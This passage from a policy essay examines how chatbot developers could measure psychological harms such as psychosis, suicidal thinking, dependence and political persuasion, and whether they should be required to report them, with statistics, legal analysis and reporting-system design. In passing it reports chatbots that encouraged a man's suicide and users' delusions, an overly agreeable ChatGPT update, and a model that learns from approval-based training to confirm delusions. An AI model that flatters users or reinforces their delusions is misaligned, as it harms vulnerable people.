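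The tolerance therefore has to rest on a judgement about how much extra harm matters. An authority might require a report when prevalence stays 20% above the baseline for four weeks. For the company with 800 million users, that would mean at least 112,000 more people with signs of psychosis or mania each week. Nobody could distinguish a rise of 2,250 people from ordinary variation and measurement error, so a report about it would not tell the authority much, even though 2,250 more people is arguably already a lot.

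Small companies have the opposite problem. An app with 200,000 users would have an expected 140 cases a week, and the alarm at three standard errors would trigger at about 175, a rise of 25%. Cases could therefore exceed a 20% tolerance in one week without clear evidence that anything had changed, so the company would need to compare longer periods.

The choice of baseline matters as much as the tolerance. If each month's figure is compared with the previous month's, a harm that grows by 1% a month never exceeds a 20% tolerance, although it grows by about 82% in five years. With a fixed baseline, it would trigger a report after 19 months. But the developer would still not have to report harm that stayed at its starting level. If a chatbot had encouraged many users' delusions from its first day, its baseline would be high, and its developer could comply for years without reporting anything.

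A fixed ceiling for every company, like the reference rate for fraud, would avoid this, but nobody yet has the data to choose one well. Gomez and colleagues expect that reliable baselines will require sustained data collection and probably figures pooled from several developers. An authority could begin with a tolerance for change and add a ceiling once it can compare companies.

AI developers should probably not set their own tolerances for harm, even though British banks set their own for outages. A long outage threatens the bank itself, so its board has a reason to choose a strict limit. A chatbot company may earn more from users who depend on its product, so it may have a reason to choose a loose one.

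### Errors in the classifier

These calculations assume that the company can tell who shows signs of psychosis. In practice a classifier, which is software that sorts conversations into categories, has to do most of the work. Its sensitivity is the share of real cases it flags. Its specificity is the share of everyone else that it correctly leaves alone. In the sample of one million users with 700 real cases, a classifier with 90% sensitivity would give these results:

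| Specificity | Real cases flagged | Mistaken flags | Share of flags that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 630 | 9,993 | 6% |
| 99.8% | 630 | 1,999 | 24% |
| 99.9% | 630 | 999 | 39% |

At a specificity of 99%, 94% of the people the classifier flags are not real cases. This would matter less if the errors stayed constant, because the company could still watch for a change. But if specificity slipped from 99.9% to 99.8%, the classifier would produce 1,000 more flags, more than the total number of real cases, and flags would rise by 61% with no change in anyone's health. A popular game in which players pretend that spies are following them might cause such a slip.

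The errors can also hide a real increase in harm. A company could cause this by making its classifier slightly stricter just before the increase, and might do so by accident during a routine upgrade.

One remedy is to freeze the classifier, so that the company uses the same version for the baseline and later figures. When it needs a better version, it can run both for a few months and compare their results. Running the new version on old conversations would be simpler, but companies delete many of those for privacy. Freezing does not help when the language in conversations changes. People invent new slang, and a new model may phrase its replies in ways the old classifier was not trained on.

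Clinicians can estimate the number of real cases by checking a sample of the flags. Suppose they read 1,000 of the 10,623 flagged by the classifier with 99% specificity and find 59 real cases. That implies about 630 real cases among all the flags, but the margin of error is about 25% either way, which is too wide to detect a 20% rise. With 99.9% specificity, reading 1,000 flags would give a margin of about 8% or better. Missed cases are harder to find. The 70 real cases that the classifier did not flag are scattered among about 990,000 other users, so clinicians would have to check about 14,000 people to find one.

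A company can also correct its figures for known errors, using a standard formula:

prevalence = (share flagged + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

The correction depends on accurate estimates of the classifier's error rates. The classifier with 99% specificity flags 1.0623% of users, and the formula gives the correct prevalence, 0.07%. But if the company believed that the specificity was 98.9%, the formula would give a prevalence below zero.

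A report should give a range as well as a single figure, and the rule must specify which end of the range counts. If a company has to report only when the lower end exceeds the tolerance, it benefits from measuring imprecisely, because a wide enough range will never trigger a report. An authority could prevent this by limiting the width of the range.

Someone outside the company needs to check all this. Under the EU's payment rules, an audit must confirm that a firm's fraud figures are complete and accurate. The firm must also document its method and any model it used, and give them to the authorities on request. An auditor of a chatbot company could keep a secret set of conversations labelled by clinicians and run the company's classifier on them every quarter. This would reveal a fall in accuracy before anyone mistook it for a rise in psychosis. The auditor would have to refresh the set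 now and then, because it would go out of date just as a frozen classifier does.

### Signals from complaints

Authorities can also look for harm in complaints from users, families and doctors, which do not depend on the developer's classifier. Drug regulators have done this for decades. They often use the proportional reporting ratio, which compares the share of one drug's reports that mention a particular condition with the same share for other drugs. *Use of proportional reporting ratios (PRRs) for signal generation* (Evans, Waller and Davis, 2001) tested the ratio on British reports of side effects.

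The same calculation would work for complaints about chatbots. These numbers are invented:

| | About delusions | About anything else | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot X | 30 | 470 | 500 |
| All other chatbots | 100 | 4,900 | 5,000 |

Delusions account for 6% of the complaints about X (30/500) and 2% of those about the others (100/5,000), a ratio of 3. Evans and colleagues required at least three cases, a ratio of at least 2, and a score of at least 4 on the chi-squared test, which measures how far the counts differ from what chance alone would be expected to produce. X meets all three criteria, with a chi-squared score of about 30.

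A signal like this is a reason to investigate, not proof that X causes delusions. Evans and colleagues found 481 signals among 15 new drugs. Of these, 70% were side effects that doctors already knew about, and 13% probably came from the disease being treated. The remaining 17%, about 80 signals, needed further work. Many signals about delusions would also come from existing illness, because people who are already unwell may be drawn to a particular chatbot.

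An authority can calculate the ratio without knowing how many people use X, but leaving out the number of users is also the method's main weakness, because the ratio can rise when harm does not. If X fixed its billing system and complaints about other matters fell from 470 to 220, the ratio would double to 6 although no more users had become delusional. The method also cannot detect a fault that the whole industry shares, because if every chatbot made delusions worse to the same degree, every ratio would be close to 1.

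Most harm never reaches a complaints database. Hazell and Shakir reviewed 37 studies of drug side effects in 2006 and found that, in the median study, 94% went unreported. In the middle half of the studies, the figure ranged from 82% to 98%. If the same range applied to chatbots, 60 complaints could represent about 330 to 3,000 cases. Under-reporting may well be worse for chatbots, since a doctor knows what she prescribed but may not know that her patient talks to a companion app. A change in the reporting rate is more dangerous than a low rate. If a well-publicised lawsuit raised the share of cases that people report from 6% to 12%, complaints would double with no increase in harm.

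*From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence* (Dai, Gradu and colleagues, 2025) describes a method for finding groups that appear among the reports more often than their share of the population would predict, while allowing for differences in reporting. Suppose 5% of a chatbot's users have received a new version and they file 12% of the complaints, which is 2.4 times their share. They may just be more likely to complain, perhaps because they are enthusiasts who notice more faults. If the authority assumes they are at most 1.5 times as likely as the average user to report a given harm, their true rate of harm is at least 2.4/1.5 = 1.6 times the average.

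Reports arrive one at a time, and an authority would want to check after each one. With an ordinary statistical test, each extra check makes a false alarm more likely. Dai and colleagues use sequential tests, which remain valid however often someone checks. The version they prefer works like a series of bets. A gambler starts with $1 and repeatedly bets that the next report will come from the group in question. If the group is not overrepresented by more than the chosen factor, she cannot expect to make money. With 29 groups and an overall false-alarm limit of 10%, the test flags a group once she has $290. A gambler with no advantage has at most a 1 in 290 chance of ever reaching $290, so the chance of falsely flagging at least one of the 29 groups is at most 10%.

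Dai and colleagues tried this on American reports of myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart, after COVID-19 vaccination. When set to detect groups overrepresented by more than a factor of two, the test flagged men aged 18 to 29 on 23 March 2021, after 61 reports, and boys aged 12 to 17 on 8 May, after 241 reports. Later studies confirmed the pattern in young men. But Dai and colleagues knew in hindsight to look at myocarditis. In early 2021, the authorities would first have needed doctors' accounts of individual patients to point them to it.

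Their second trial, on mortgages, was harder. They used real refusals by three large American lenders, simulated who would complain, and looked for groups that lenders refused unusually often despite healthy finances. When applicants with healthy finances were most likely to complain, the betting test raised its first alarm after an average of 638 reports, and the group it flagged had a refusal rate 70% above average. Results were worse when applicants with the weakest finances complained most. At one setting, the fastest of their tests flagged groups whose true rate was on average only 5% above normal. Complaints about chatbots could mislead in the same way if the people who complained most were not those the chatbot had harmed most.

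The method needs the share of users in each group, which only the developer is likely to know. A reporting duty could require developers to supply it. Like the proportional reporting ratio, the method misses harm that affects everyone equally, because no group is overrepresented in that case.

Someone also has to choose the harm and the groups in advance. *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* (2025) describes a looser option, in which software groups similar reports into clusters for people to interpret. The SCRIBE project does this with clinicians' feedback to find types of error that could endanger patients. Clustering gives no statistical guarantee, but it might reveal a kind of harm that no existing category covers.

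### Whether an update caused the change

A breach of a tolerance shows that something changed, but the chatbot may not be the cause. Prevalence might rise because of a recession, or because a rival banned its most troubled users and they switched to this chatbot. Developers are unusually well placed to find out whether the chatbot is the cause, because they decide who gets each new version and when.

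The strongest method is a randomised holdback, in which a company releases an update but keeps some randomly chosen users on the old version for a while. Suppose ten million users get the update, ten million others do not, and reliable checks a month later find these numbers with signs of delusional thinking:

- old version: 7,000 (0.070%);
- new version: 8,400 (0.084%).

The difference is 1,400 people, with a standard error of about 124, so chance is not a plausible explanation. Recessions and rivals' policies affect both groups equally, so the update caused roughly 1,400 additional people to show these signs, though nobody can say which of the 8,400 they were. The European Commission's causal test fails when a chatbot raises a risk only slightly. A report about the rate avoids this problem because no single case has to pass a test of probability.

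If a company does not want to randomise, it can stage the release. Suppose France gets the update in March and Spain in May. By April the rate has risen by 0.015 percentage points in France and by 0.005 in Spain. The difference, 0.010 points, is an estimate of the update's effect. This estimate is less reliable than one from a holdback because something else may have happened in France that month. Comparing everyone before and after a release is weaker still, but it may be the only option after an emergency fix.

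Company B could run a holdback on its companion app too, as long as company A still offered the old model.

Even a perfect holdback measures only what the company counts. If an update made a chatbot gentler, people might mention suicidal thoughts they would otherwise have kept to themselves. The rate of suicidal messages would then rise even if the update were saving lives. To find out whether people were worse off or just more open, the company would have to survey a sample from each group some weeks later. A large developer could easily recruit the roughly 3,100 people needed to detect a slight shift in loneliness, though the people doing worst might be the least likely to answer.

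One ethical objection is that the company would be testing on people who may be vulnerable without asking them. But without a holdback, the company would usually give the update to everyone, so more people would be exposed and the company would learn less. The objection is stronger once the first results look bad, and the company should then stop the release rather than wait for a more precise estimate.

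A holdback also compares one version of the chatbot with another, so if both make users equally dependent, the measured difference is zero. Measuring the harm of having the chatbot at all would require a group of people who go without it, and a company can't randomly assign its existing customers to that group.

### Harms that are hardest to measure

These methods suit delusions and suicidal thinking best, because both can leave recognisable signs in a conversation and an update can change their frequency within weeks. Dependence is harder to measure, because a company can track hours of use and late-night messages, but a heavy user may be lonely, or writing a novel. Measures of users' wellbeing miss harm to people who never use the product, such as the girls in Almendralejo. A company could count the fake nude images its system made, but it would not know how many people saw them.

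Almost every step is hard to apply to slow shifts in belief. Suppose a chatbot moves the average opinion of fifty million people on immigration by two points in a year. There is no agreed category of harm for this, since the change may be an improvement. There is also no stable baseline, because opinions on immigration already move with elections and the news. A classifier would have little to detect, because users who have been persuaded may never say so. Few users would be likely to complain, since people who have come to believe something false tend to be satisfied with the conversation.

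A holdback could work in theory, but the company would have to keep one group of users on an old version for a year. If opinions have a standard deviation of 30 points on the 100-point scale, a two-point difference between the groups would be detectable with about 3,500 people in each. If the effect built up evenly over the year, a four-week holdback would have to detect a difference of about 0.15 points. That would take about 600,000 people in each group, all of whom would have to answer questions about their politics. Users also talk to one another, so some of the effect would spread from one group to the other. And if the old version leaned the same way as the new one, the holdback would show no difference.

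The survey itself would be a risk, because a company that recorded the political opinions of a million users, and which arguments had changed their minds, would know a great deal about how to manipulate them.

Testing the chatbot is safer than testing its users. Every month, an auditor could ask it the same few hundred questions about immigration, posing as different kinds of people, and measure how slanted the answers were and how many of their claims were false. A tolerance could apply to those figures, and a sudden change after an update would be easy to see. But the figures would measure only what the chatbot tells people, and nobody knows how to work out from that how many people believe it.

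## Arguments for and against making developers report

Large developers could probably measure delusions and suicidal thinking among their users well enough to report a change. The case for legally requiring them to report figures on mental health is fairly strong, but for shifts in political belief, objections about free speech and privacy outweigh the case for a duty.

### Learning of harm from the news

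The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, called for a national AI incident reporting system shortly before the UK's 2024 general election, according to ITPro's *Concern over AI harms prompts calls for UK incident reporting system*. Shaffer Shane wrote in *AI incident reporting* that news outlets had recorded more than 10,000 AI safety incidents since 2014, but the department in charge of AI policy had no central, up-to-date picture of them. He wanted the government to learn of new harms "not through the news, but through proven processes of incident reporting".

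He lists harm from AI companions, tutors and therapists as one of the gaps. People trust these systems deeply and tell them a lot, which he thinks could lead to abuse, manipulation, radicalisation or dangerous advice. He gives the example of a chatbot that encouraged a Belgian man to end his life in 2023.

Journalists and lawyers are fairly good at finding deaths but much worse at finding harm that leads to neither a death nor a lawsuit, and they cannot count that harm. A sceptic could reply that journalists did find the Belgian case, but it involved a death. If the number of users with signs of delusion rose by a fifth, journalists would not know unless the company told someone.

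Shaffer Shane's argument therefore succeeds, but it supports regular reporting of figures better than it supports more reports of single events. If reports were required only after another death, the government would mostly learn about cases it would have read about anyway, though sooner and perhaps with the transcripts. His immediate recommendations are also modest, and none would oblige a private developer to report anything. He recommends that the government report incidents in its own use of AI, ask regulators and experts where the worst gaps are, and build up staff who could run a trial database.

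### Figures that companies publish voluntarily

A critic might question the need for a reporting requirement, since OpenAI has published estimates of distress among its users and researchers at Anthropic helped publish rates for Claude. One reason to require reporting is that nobody can compare the two sets of figures, because OpenAI counted users and the Claude study counted conversations. Another is that a company can withhold its next figure if it dislikes the result.

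A company can also put itself at a disadvantage by publishing figures when its competitors don't. Platformer could turn OpenAI's percentages into alarming headcounts, but journalists could not do the same for a rival that had released no percentages. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) lists this among the obstacles to voluntary reporting: developers may withhold information unless they know that their competitors will be equally exposed. The paper suggests that companies could each pay a deposit and get it back in stages for reporting in good faith. That might work among companies that already want to cooperate, but a company that expects bad figures has the least reason to join.

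Companies will probably resist a legal duty to report, as other industries did. *What Data Was Your AI Trained On?* (Whitmer and Rashkovich, 2026) defends a California law on AI training data by recalling earlier fights over disclosure. The US Congress passed the Food, Drug and Cosmetic Act only after an untested solvent in a medicine had killed more than 100 people. It did not require drug companies to report adverse events until thalidomide had caused thousands of birth defects in Europe.

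This history shows that an industry's protests are poor evidence against a disclosure rule, but not that every such rule is good. The comparison with thalidomide is also limited, because doctors could see the injuries in newborns. Legislators who wait for an equally visible disaster from chatbots may wait indefinitely while people become ill.

### Warning other developers

Chatbots from different companies can share a fault because the companies train them in similar ways. Suppose company A finds that rewarding its model for answers users like also teaches it to agree with their delusions. If A reports this early, other developers can check their own models.

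Kolt and colleagues propose a system in which developers would tell only governments how they build their models, but would share information about risks, harms and safeguards with one another and with independent experts. Developers would receive this information only if they also contributed. To protect trade secrets, an incident report would describe the dangerous use but not the training method.

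In A's case, though, the training method is the fault. Kolt and colleagues acknowledge that the two kinds of information overlap, and they do not precisely define where one ends and the other begins. An authority might avoid this problem by telling all developers to test whether training on users' approval makes their models confirm delusions, without naming A or describing its exact method.

A reporting duty warns other companies only if someone at the authority has the job of passing warnings on. California keeps developers' incident reports out of public records and summarises them once a year, so one developer's warning could reach other companies many months late.

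### Records that lawyers could use

Sean McGregor founded the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported AI harms, and hoped that companies would contribute to it, but few have. In *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem*, McGregor (2026) blames the law of damages. A person who sues must show that she suffered harm, and her lawyers could use the company's own account of what went wrong as evidence. The companies that understand failures best are therefore the most reluctant to write them down. In March 2026, a jury found Meta and Google liable in a trial about social media addiction, while about 2,000 other lawsuits were pending.

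A good argument for making developers report is that companies will volunteer the least information when they have the most to hide. The most serious practical objection is that a company can avoid having anything to report by not looking for harms. Kolt and colleagues warn that a legal obligation to disclose safety tests may deter some developers from testing rigorously.

A law that requires companies to report only the harm they know about could give them a reason to stop looking for it. Suppose companies A and C run chatbots that affect their users in exactly the same way. A pays clinicians to check a sample of conversations every week and finds signs of psychosis or mania in 0.07% of users, while C checks nothing. Under such a law, A would have to hand over figures that could embarrass it in court, and C could comply by sending nothing.

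A duty to measure would remove C's advantage, because every chatbot company above a certain size would have to look for the same signs, using the same definitions. California's SB 243 already requires operators to measure suicidal thoughts, but not to report them. C could still choose software that misses most cases, so someone outside the company would have to check it. A fixed list of signs would also miss harms that nobody has thought of yet. If a researcher at A wanted to study whether its chatbot was damaging marriages, the company's lawyers would still have the same reason to discourage her.

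Legal protection for companies that report could reduce their incentive not to look for harms. Kolt and colleagues suggest safe harbours like those in environmental and financial regulation, which shield a company from liability that arises from its reports. If reporting a harm blocked every claim about it, a company could gain immunity by filing a short form, and the family of the man whose delusions the companion app encouraged would lose their case. A narrower rule would stop claimants from using the report as proof of fault but let them prove the harm in other ways. This would weaken that incentive without removing it, because lawyers could still ask for the conversations behind the figures.

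Kolt and colleagues propose sometimes removing a developer's name from reports that go to competitors and outside experts, but not from those that go to governments. This would give developers limited protection, because so few chatbots have hundreds of millions of users that the totals in a report would often identify the company.

McGregor advises governments to begin with security incidents, for which they already have institutions and broad political support, and to add other harms later. He sees H.R. 9333, a bill introduced in Congress in June 2026, as compatible with this approach because it starts with definitions and voluntary measures. His plan is politically realistic, but its first stage would produce no information about psychological harm, and governments might never add the other harms.

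He also points out that companies already collect complaints, bug reports and notes on flaws in their models without calling them harm. Legislators could now ask for counts of complaints about delusions or dependence. Companies would find it easier to report these complaints than to report that they had injured people.

### Who decides what counts as manipulation

Manipulation is hard to distinguish from honest argument in a real conversation. A chatbot that describes death from lung cancer to a smoker is appealing to fear. Google DeepMind's researchers counted such appeals among manipulative tactics, but many doctors would approve of this one.

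The vagueness becomes dangerous when the subject is politics. Suppose a law requires A to report large-scale manipulation, and A finds that its chatbot has moved fifty million users two points towards stricter immigration policy. A government that favours immigration could call this manipulation and demand an explanation. After an election, its successor could drop the matter and investigate a rival company whose chatbot had moved users the other way. Even without the threat of a fine, a company might retrain its chatbot to suit whoever was in power to avoid an investigation, and the duty would then give officials influence over what fifty million people hear.

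Civil-liberties groups have raised a similar fear about reporting rules for social media. The Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press urged a federal court to rule against a California law that made platforms report how they handled hate speech and disinformation. It warned that a ruling for California would endanger the press's editorial independence, because New York had adopted similar requirements that would also cover news organisations' websites. FIRE, a free-speech group, says on its *X Corp. v. Bonta* page that the California law compelled companies to address a host of controversial subjects.

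One way to reduce the danger is to count a chatbot's manipulative techniques instead of measuring people's opinions. Inventing a deadline or pretending to be human is wrong whichever political side the chatbot takes. But Google DeepMind's policy experiments suggest that an authority would learn from these counts how the chatbot behaves and very little about its effect on public opinion. The danger remains because developers required to report changes in political belief would still have to measure the opinions themselves.

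None of this is a good reason to avoid counting users who are planning suicide, because no political party has a stake in the count. Delusions are harder to separate from politics. A reporting category for "false beliefs" would include both a man who believes that his neighbours have put microphones in his teeth, who is probably ill, and a man who believes, perhaps wrongly, that his country's last election was stolen. Millions of people may share the second man's belief, and psychiatrists do not usually call a belief a delusion if it is common in the person's community. A category limited to clinical signs of psychosis would include only the first man and would keep the authority out of most political arguments.

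### The First Amendment

In the United States, a law that makes a company disclose something compels it to speak, so the company can challenge the law under the First Amendment to the Constitution. Sokhansanj and Arnold (2026), in *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws*, describe three standards that courts apply:

- Strict scrutiny is the default when a law dictates what someone must say. The state must show that the law is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest, and few laws survive.
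- Intermediate scrutiny applies to commercial speech, such as advertising. The law must directly advance a substantial interest and go no further than necessary.
- Zauderer review, named after a Supreme Court case, applies to commercial disclosures that are "purely factual and uncontroversial". Most laws survive it.

The law that the Reporters Committee opposed applied to social media companies with at least $100 million in yearly revenue. Twice a year, they had to tell California's Attorney General whether and how they defined six kinds of content, including hate speech, disinformation, and extremism or radicalisation. They also had to report how many items they had flagged in each category. In September 2024 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, ordered a temporary block on these requirements. Judge Milan Smith wrote in *X Corp. v. Bonta*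 (2024) that companies would have to convey their views on "intensely debated and politically fraught topics" in the reports. He applied strict scrutiny and found that California could have required less.

The block covered the counts as well as the definitions, so asking for numbers instead of content is not a reliable way around the First Amendment. A company could not count manipulated users, for example, without first deciding what manipulation is. One of the six categories included radicalisation, which is among the harms that Shaffer Shane wants the British government to be told about.

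Another Ninth Circuit ruling concerned harms closer to psychological ones. California had required online services to report whether their products could expose children to harmful content. According to the Congressional Research Service's *First Amendment Challenges to Regulation of Social Media* (2026), the court decided that this made companies "opine on potential speech-based harms to children" and contrasted the requirement with duties to disclose plain facts. California could try to distinguish a chatbot law because the earlier case concerned harm from other people's content, while a chatbot's replies are the company's own product.

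Courts have also rejected compulsory health warnings. Texas required pornography sites to warn of health effects, and a federal appeals court blocked the rule, citing "dueling experts and studies". Experts know even less about whether chatbots cause psychosis, so a state would struggle to defend a law requiring a company to announce that its chatbot does. It could more easily defend a law requiring the company to report how many users showed certain signs of psychosis, without saying what caused them.

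Several judges in 2026 have ruled more favorably on disclosure laws. In August, Judge John Cronan dismissed X's challenge to a New York law on how platforms deal with hate speech, extremism and disinformation. He held that it required companies only "to speak truthfully about their offerings", as quoted in Insurance Journal's *Judge Dismisses Musk’s X Suit Against New York Law on Hate-Speech, Disinformation* (2026). In March, another federal judge refused xAI's request to block the California law that makes AI developers publish summaries of their training data. However, he applied intermediate scrutiny and saw "a distinct possibility" that xAI would eventually win.

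xAI appealed. At the hearing on 18 November, the Ninth Circuit judges seemed sceptical of its case and mentioned recent decisions upholding disclosure laws on drug prices and climate change, as Atkins reported in *9th Circ. Doubts XAI's Challenge To Calif.'s AI Disclosure Law* (2026). They had not published a decision by 28 November, according to Popular AI's *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (2026).

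Sokhansanj and Arnold advise legislators to ask companies for facts rather than judgements, and to avoid making them adopt the government's view of a contested issue. The last column below applies that advice to four possible questions. Its entries are predictions based on rulings about other kinds of law.

| What a law could ask for | What the company would have to judge | Chance in court |
|---|---|---|
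| Hours of use per user | Very little | Good |
| Share of users with signs of suicidal planning | Whether each case fits a clinical definition | Fair |
| Share of users who are emotionally dependent | Where attachment becomes unhealthy | Uncertain |
| Number of users manipulated about politics | Which kinds of influence are illegitimate | Poor |

Even the second question carries some legal risk. Sokhansanj and Arnold suspect that judges are warier of disclosures that make a product look harmful, as a count of suicidal users would.

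A court could also find a duty to measure unduly burdensome. Arkansas required platforms to give parents a dashboard showing how their children used a site, and a court found this unduly burdensome because platforms would have had to collect every visitor's age and every child's identity. A chatbot company would have a weaker complaint because it could sample conversations it already stores without identifying anyone.

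The First Amendment does not apply in the EU, where the Digital Services Act already requires the largest platforms and search engines to assess their effects on elections and mental well-being. Officials there could also use such powers to police opinion, but European companies would need other legal grounds to resist.

### Reading private conversations

To count users in distress, a company must use software, and sometimes clinicians, to read conversations that people thought were private. Some of those people will have told the chatbot things they have told nobody else.

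In the EU, this objection has legal force. Article 9 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) prohibits companies from processing data about a person's health or political opinions unless an exception applies. A label such as "possible psychosis" on someone's account is almost certainly health data, even if the label is wrong. One exception is explicit consent, but people with paranoid delusions seem especially likely to refuse, and the figures would omit those who did. Another exception allows processing for reasons of substantial public interest under a law that is proportionate and protects the people concerned. A reporting duty could therefore give measurement a firmer legal basis than it has now, as long as legislators kept the intrusion small.

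Sampling is the best way to do that. Take the earlier example of a chatbot with 800 million weekly users, and suppose the company checks a fresh random sample of one million each week. The chance that it selects a particular weekly user at least once in a year is

1 − (1 − 1/800)^52 ≈ 0.063,

or about 6%. With an accurate classifier, a sample of this size is large enough to reveal a 20% rise in signs of psychosis. The company could strip out names before the check, delete the labels afterwards and send the authority only totals. It would have to withhold totals for very small groups, since a figure for 13-year-olds in Malta might identify a child.

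If names are removed, a clinician who finds that someone in the sample is planning to kill himself that night cannot reach him. The company would need a separate safeguard to catch such cases during the conversation. California already requires operators of companion chatbots to detect suicidal thoughts for this purpose, so counting them would intrude little further on users, though looking for delusions or dependence would intrude more.

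Other people may also want the labels once they exist. After another attack like the school shooting in British Columbia, politicians might demand the names of everyone the software had flagged as delusional, though nearly all of them would be harmless. A reporting law should require only totals from companies and forbid them to use the labels for advertising or pass them to insurers or employers.

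With limits like these, the privacy objection does not defeat a duty to count signs of mental illness on a very large service. The objection is stronger against a duty on small services, which would have to check every user and might still miss a 20% rise. It is also stronger against measuring political belief, because a company would have to record people's politics to find out whether its chatbot had changed them, and Article 9 protects that information as well.

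### Too many reports

An authority that receives thousands of minor reports may overlook an urgent one. The European Commission gave a similar reason for limiting reports of fundamental-rights breaches to large-scale cases. The rate of distorted beliefs that Sharma and colleagues found implies about 76,000 severe cases a day on a very large chatbot. Reporting each one would produce nearly 28 million notices a year. At five minutes per notice, the authority would need about 1,300 full-time staff for that chatbot alone.

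Reporting periodic totals would avoid an excessive number of reports. Ten large companies that each sent figures every quarter would produce 40 documents a year. The volume of reports is a good reason to reject case-by-case reporting of mild harm, but a weak argument against periodic reporting.

Companies can also overload the authority by being cautious. A company that fears a fine for missing a report but faces no penalty for sending a needless one will report anything doubtful. A numerical threshold would help, because staff could see whether it had been crossed. The authority would still need people who understood the figures. Kolt and colleagues list a lack of such expertise among the main obstacles, and McGregor notes that governments do not yet have the infrastructure to analyse AI incident data on a large scale.

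### Small companies and open models

Some developers release open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. These developers cannot see the conversations people have with the models on their own computers or through another company's app. They could report their test results and any complaints they received, but not how many users had become dependent on the models.

A duty to report prevalence should therefore fall on whichever company runs the chatbot. In the companion app example, that is company B, even if company A made the model. Nobody can count the people who run an open model at home, which limits what any reporting duty could reveal, but that doesn't justify exempting companies that can see how people use their products.

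This approach would cover many small companies, which could find clinicians and audits expensive. Legislators often address this with a revenue threshold, as California did in its social media law and in SB 53. Revenue is a poor guide to psychological harm, because a free companion app could have millions of lonely users and hardly any income. The number of users is a better guide, because it determines how many people a fault could hurt and whether the company's figures would be meaningful.

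A threshold based on the number of users would leave out some risky products. An app with 200,000 users that encourages them to fall in love with a character might harm a larger share of them than ChatGPT does. The company behind such an app cannot produce reliable weekly statistics, but it knows when a family writes to say a user has died. The threshold should exempt the company from reporting statistics but not from reporting deaths.

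### Political facts that a company could report

Authorities could still ask about political uses of chatbots without asking companies to measure their users' opinions. A company could report how many accounts it had closed for breaking its own rules on political campaigning. The rules would be the company's rather than the state's, which matters in American law. The Congressional Research Service quotes a federal appeals court's observation that although a platform's policies may be controversial, "the fact that they are what they are is not".

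A company could also disclose whether it has instructed its chatbot to favour a party or a policy, which can be checked against its records. An auditor could test whether the chatbot gives the correct election date and list of documents voters must bring, since few people dispute those answers.

None of these facts would show that a chatbot had unintentionally shifted fifty million people's views on immigration. Independent researchers would be better placed to look for such a shift, by surveying volunteers about their views before and after months of using the chatbot. They could publish their findings without any government requiring a company to keep records of its users' politics.

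## How a new duty could fit beside the existing ones

Legislators could extend the present rules to psychological harm from chatbots in four ways. They could widen the definition of a reportable incident, require regular reports of figures on harm, require a notice when a measured harm exceeds a set limit, or open a reporting channel for users and clinicians. In April 2025, OpenAI released and quickly withdrew an update that made ChatGPT too agreeable. What was reported about that update would have depended on the option chosen, and two of the four might have produced no report.

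### Seven design choices

Wei and Heim describe an incident reporting system by seven choices:

- its goal, which is to learn from failures or to hold companies accountable;
- who sends reports and who receives them;
- whether it covers safety, security or violations of rights;
- how far a danger must have developed, from a flaw in the system to a near miss or actual harm;
- whether reporting is voluntary or compulsory;
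- who learns the reporter's identity;
- what happens after a report, such as publication, an audit or a fine.

A combination that works in one industry can fail in another. Since 1975, American aviation workers have sent more than two million voluntary reports to the Aviation Safety Reporting System. NASA runs the system and removes identifying details, and the aviation regulator generally cannot use the reports to punish anyone. The American railway regulator set up a similar system, also run by NASA, but only 23 of 800 railway companies took part, and some later withdrew because they thought it ineffective.

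Wei and Heim doubt that AI developers would join a voluntary reporting system, because they compete hard and have been reluctant to share technical information. That is a reason to make companies' reports compulsory and to keep voluntary reporting for individuals.

### The four options

A wider definition would change the present laws least, since the deadlines and authorities already exist. Legislators could add serious psychological harm to the list of reportable outcomes, but they would have to word it carefully. Wei and Heim note that American car makers exploited unclear rules about which documents on safety defects they had to hand over. One manufacturer denied that a problem concerned safety and later recalled cars because of it. Some states' data breach laws exempted encrypted data, and companies failed to report breaches in which thieves had also taken the encryption key. A chatbot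 company could similarly avoid reporting a psychological harm by claiming that it was not "serious".

Legislators would also have to decide whether near misses count. In a hospital study that Wei and Heim cite, fewer than 1% of reported safety incidents caused major harm and 82% caused none. A definition limited to confirmed harm would exclude most of the incidents a company could learn from.

Periodic prevalence figures would suit slow changes best, but they fit awkwardly into Wei and Heim's scheme. Its scale from flaw to harm describes single events, and prevalence is a rate.

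A tolerance notice would use the same measurements as periodic reports and reach the authority sooner. It could not replace those reports, because a company that does not measure regularly cannot know that it has crossed a tolerance.

The fourth option would collect reports from people outside the company. Wei and Heim point to pesticides, which can harm people far from the manufacturer. American authorities learn about these cases from farm workers, doctors, laboratories, hospitals and poison control centres. Knowledge of psychological harm from chatbots is similarly scattered.

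Few people would use a government website, though. In a European Commission poll Wei and Heim cite, 81% of consumers who had a problem with a product told the retailer or service provider, and only 10% told a government agency. Users should therefore be able to report harm inside the chatbot, and the company should have to forward reports of serious harm. Clinicians could have their own form. The US Food and Drug Administration's MedWatch system already has different forms for different kinds of reporter.

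The deadlines and publication rules below are suggestions.

| | Wider definition | Periodic figures | Tolerance notice | Open channel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main goal | Accountability | Learning | Learning | Learning |
| Who reports | Developer, or company running the chatbot | Company running the chatbot | Company running the chatbot | Users, families, clinicians, employees |
| What | One serious case or near miss | Prevalence of agreed signs, by version | Size and date of the breach, and the version | One person's experience |
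| To whom | AI authority | AI authority | AI authority | A contact point that forwards reports |
| How fast | 15 days | Every three months | Three days | At any time |
| Compulsory? | Yes | Yes | Yes | Only for companies, which must forward reports |
| Who knows the reporter | The authority | The public | The authority, then the public | The contact point |
| What the public sees | Yearly summary | Each company's figures | The breach, after an investigation | Totals |
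| What it would miss | Gradual harm, and cases the company never hears of | Short, sudden faults | Steady or unmeasured harm | Harm that people do not notice or do not link to a chatbot |

All four options are mainly about safety. Harm to dignity, such as the harm caused by fake nude images, is closer to a rights violation, and Wei and Heim found that most safety reporting systems do not accept reports of rights violations. A new duty would need a separate category for them.

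### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

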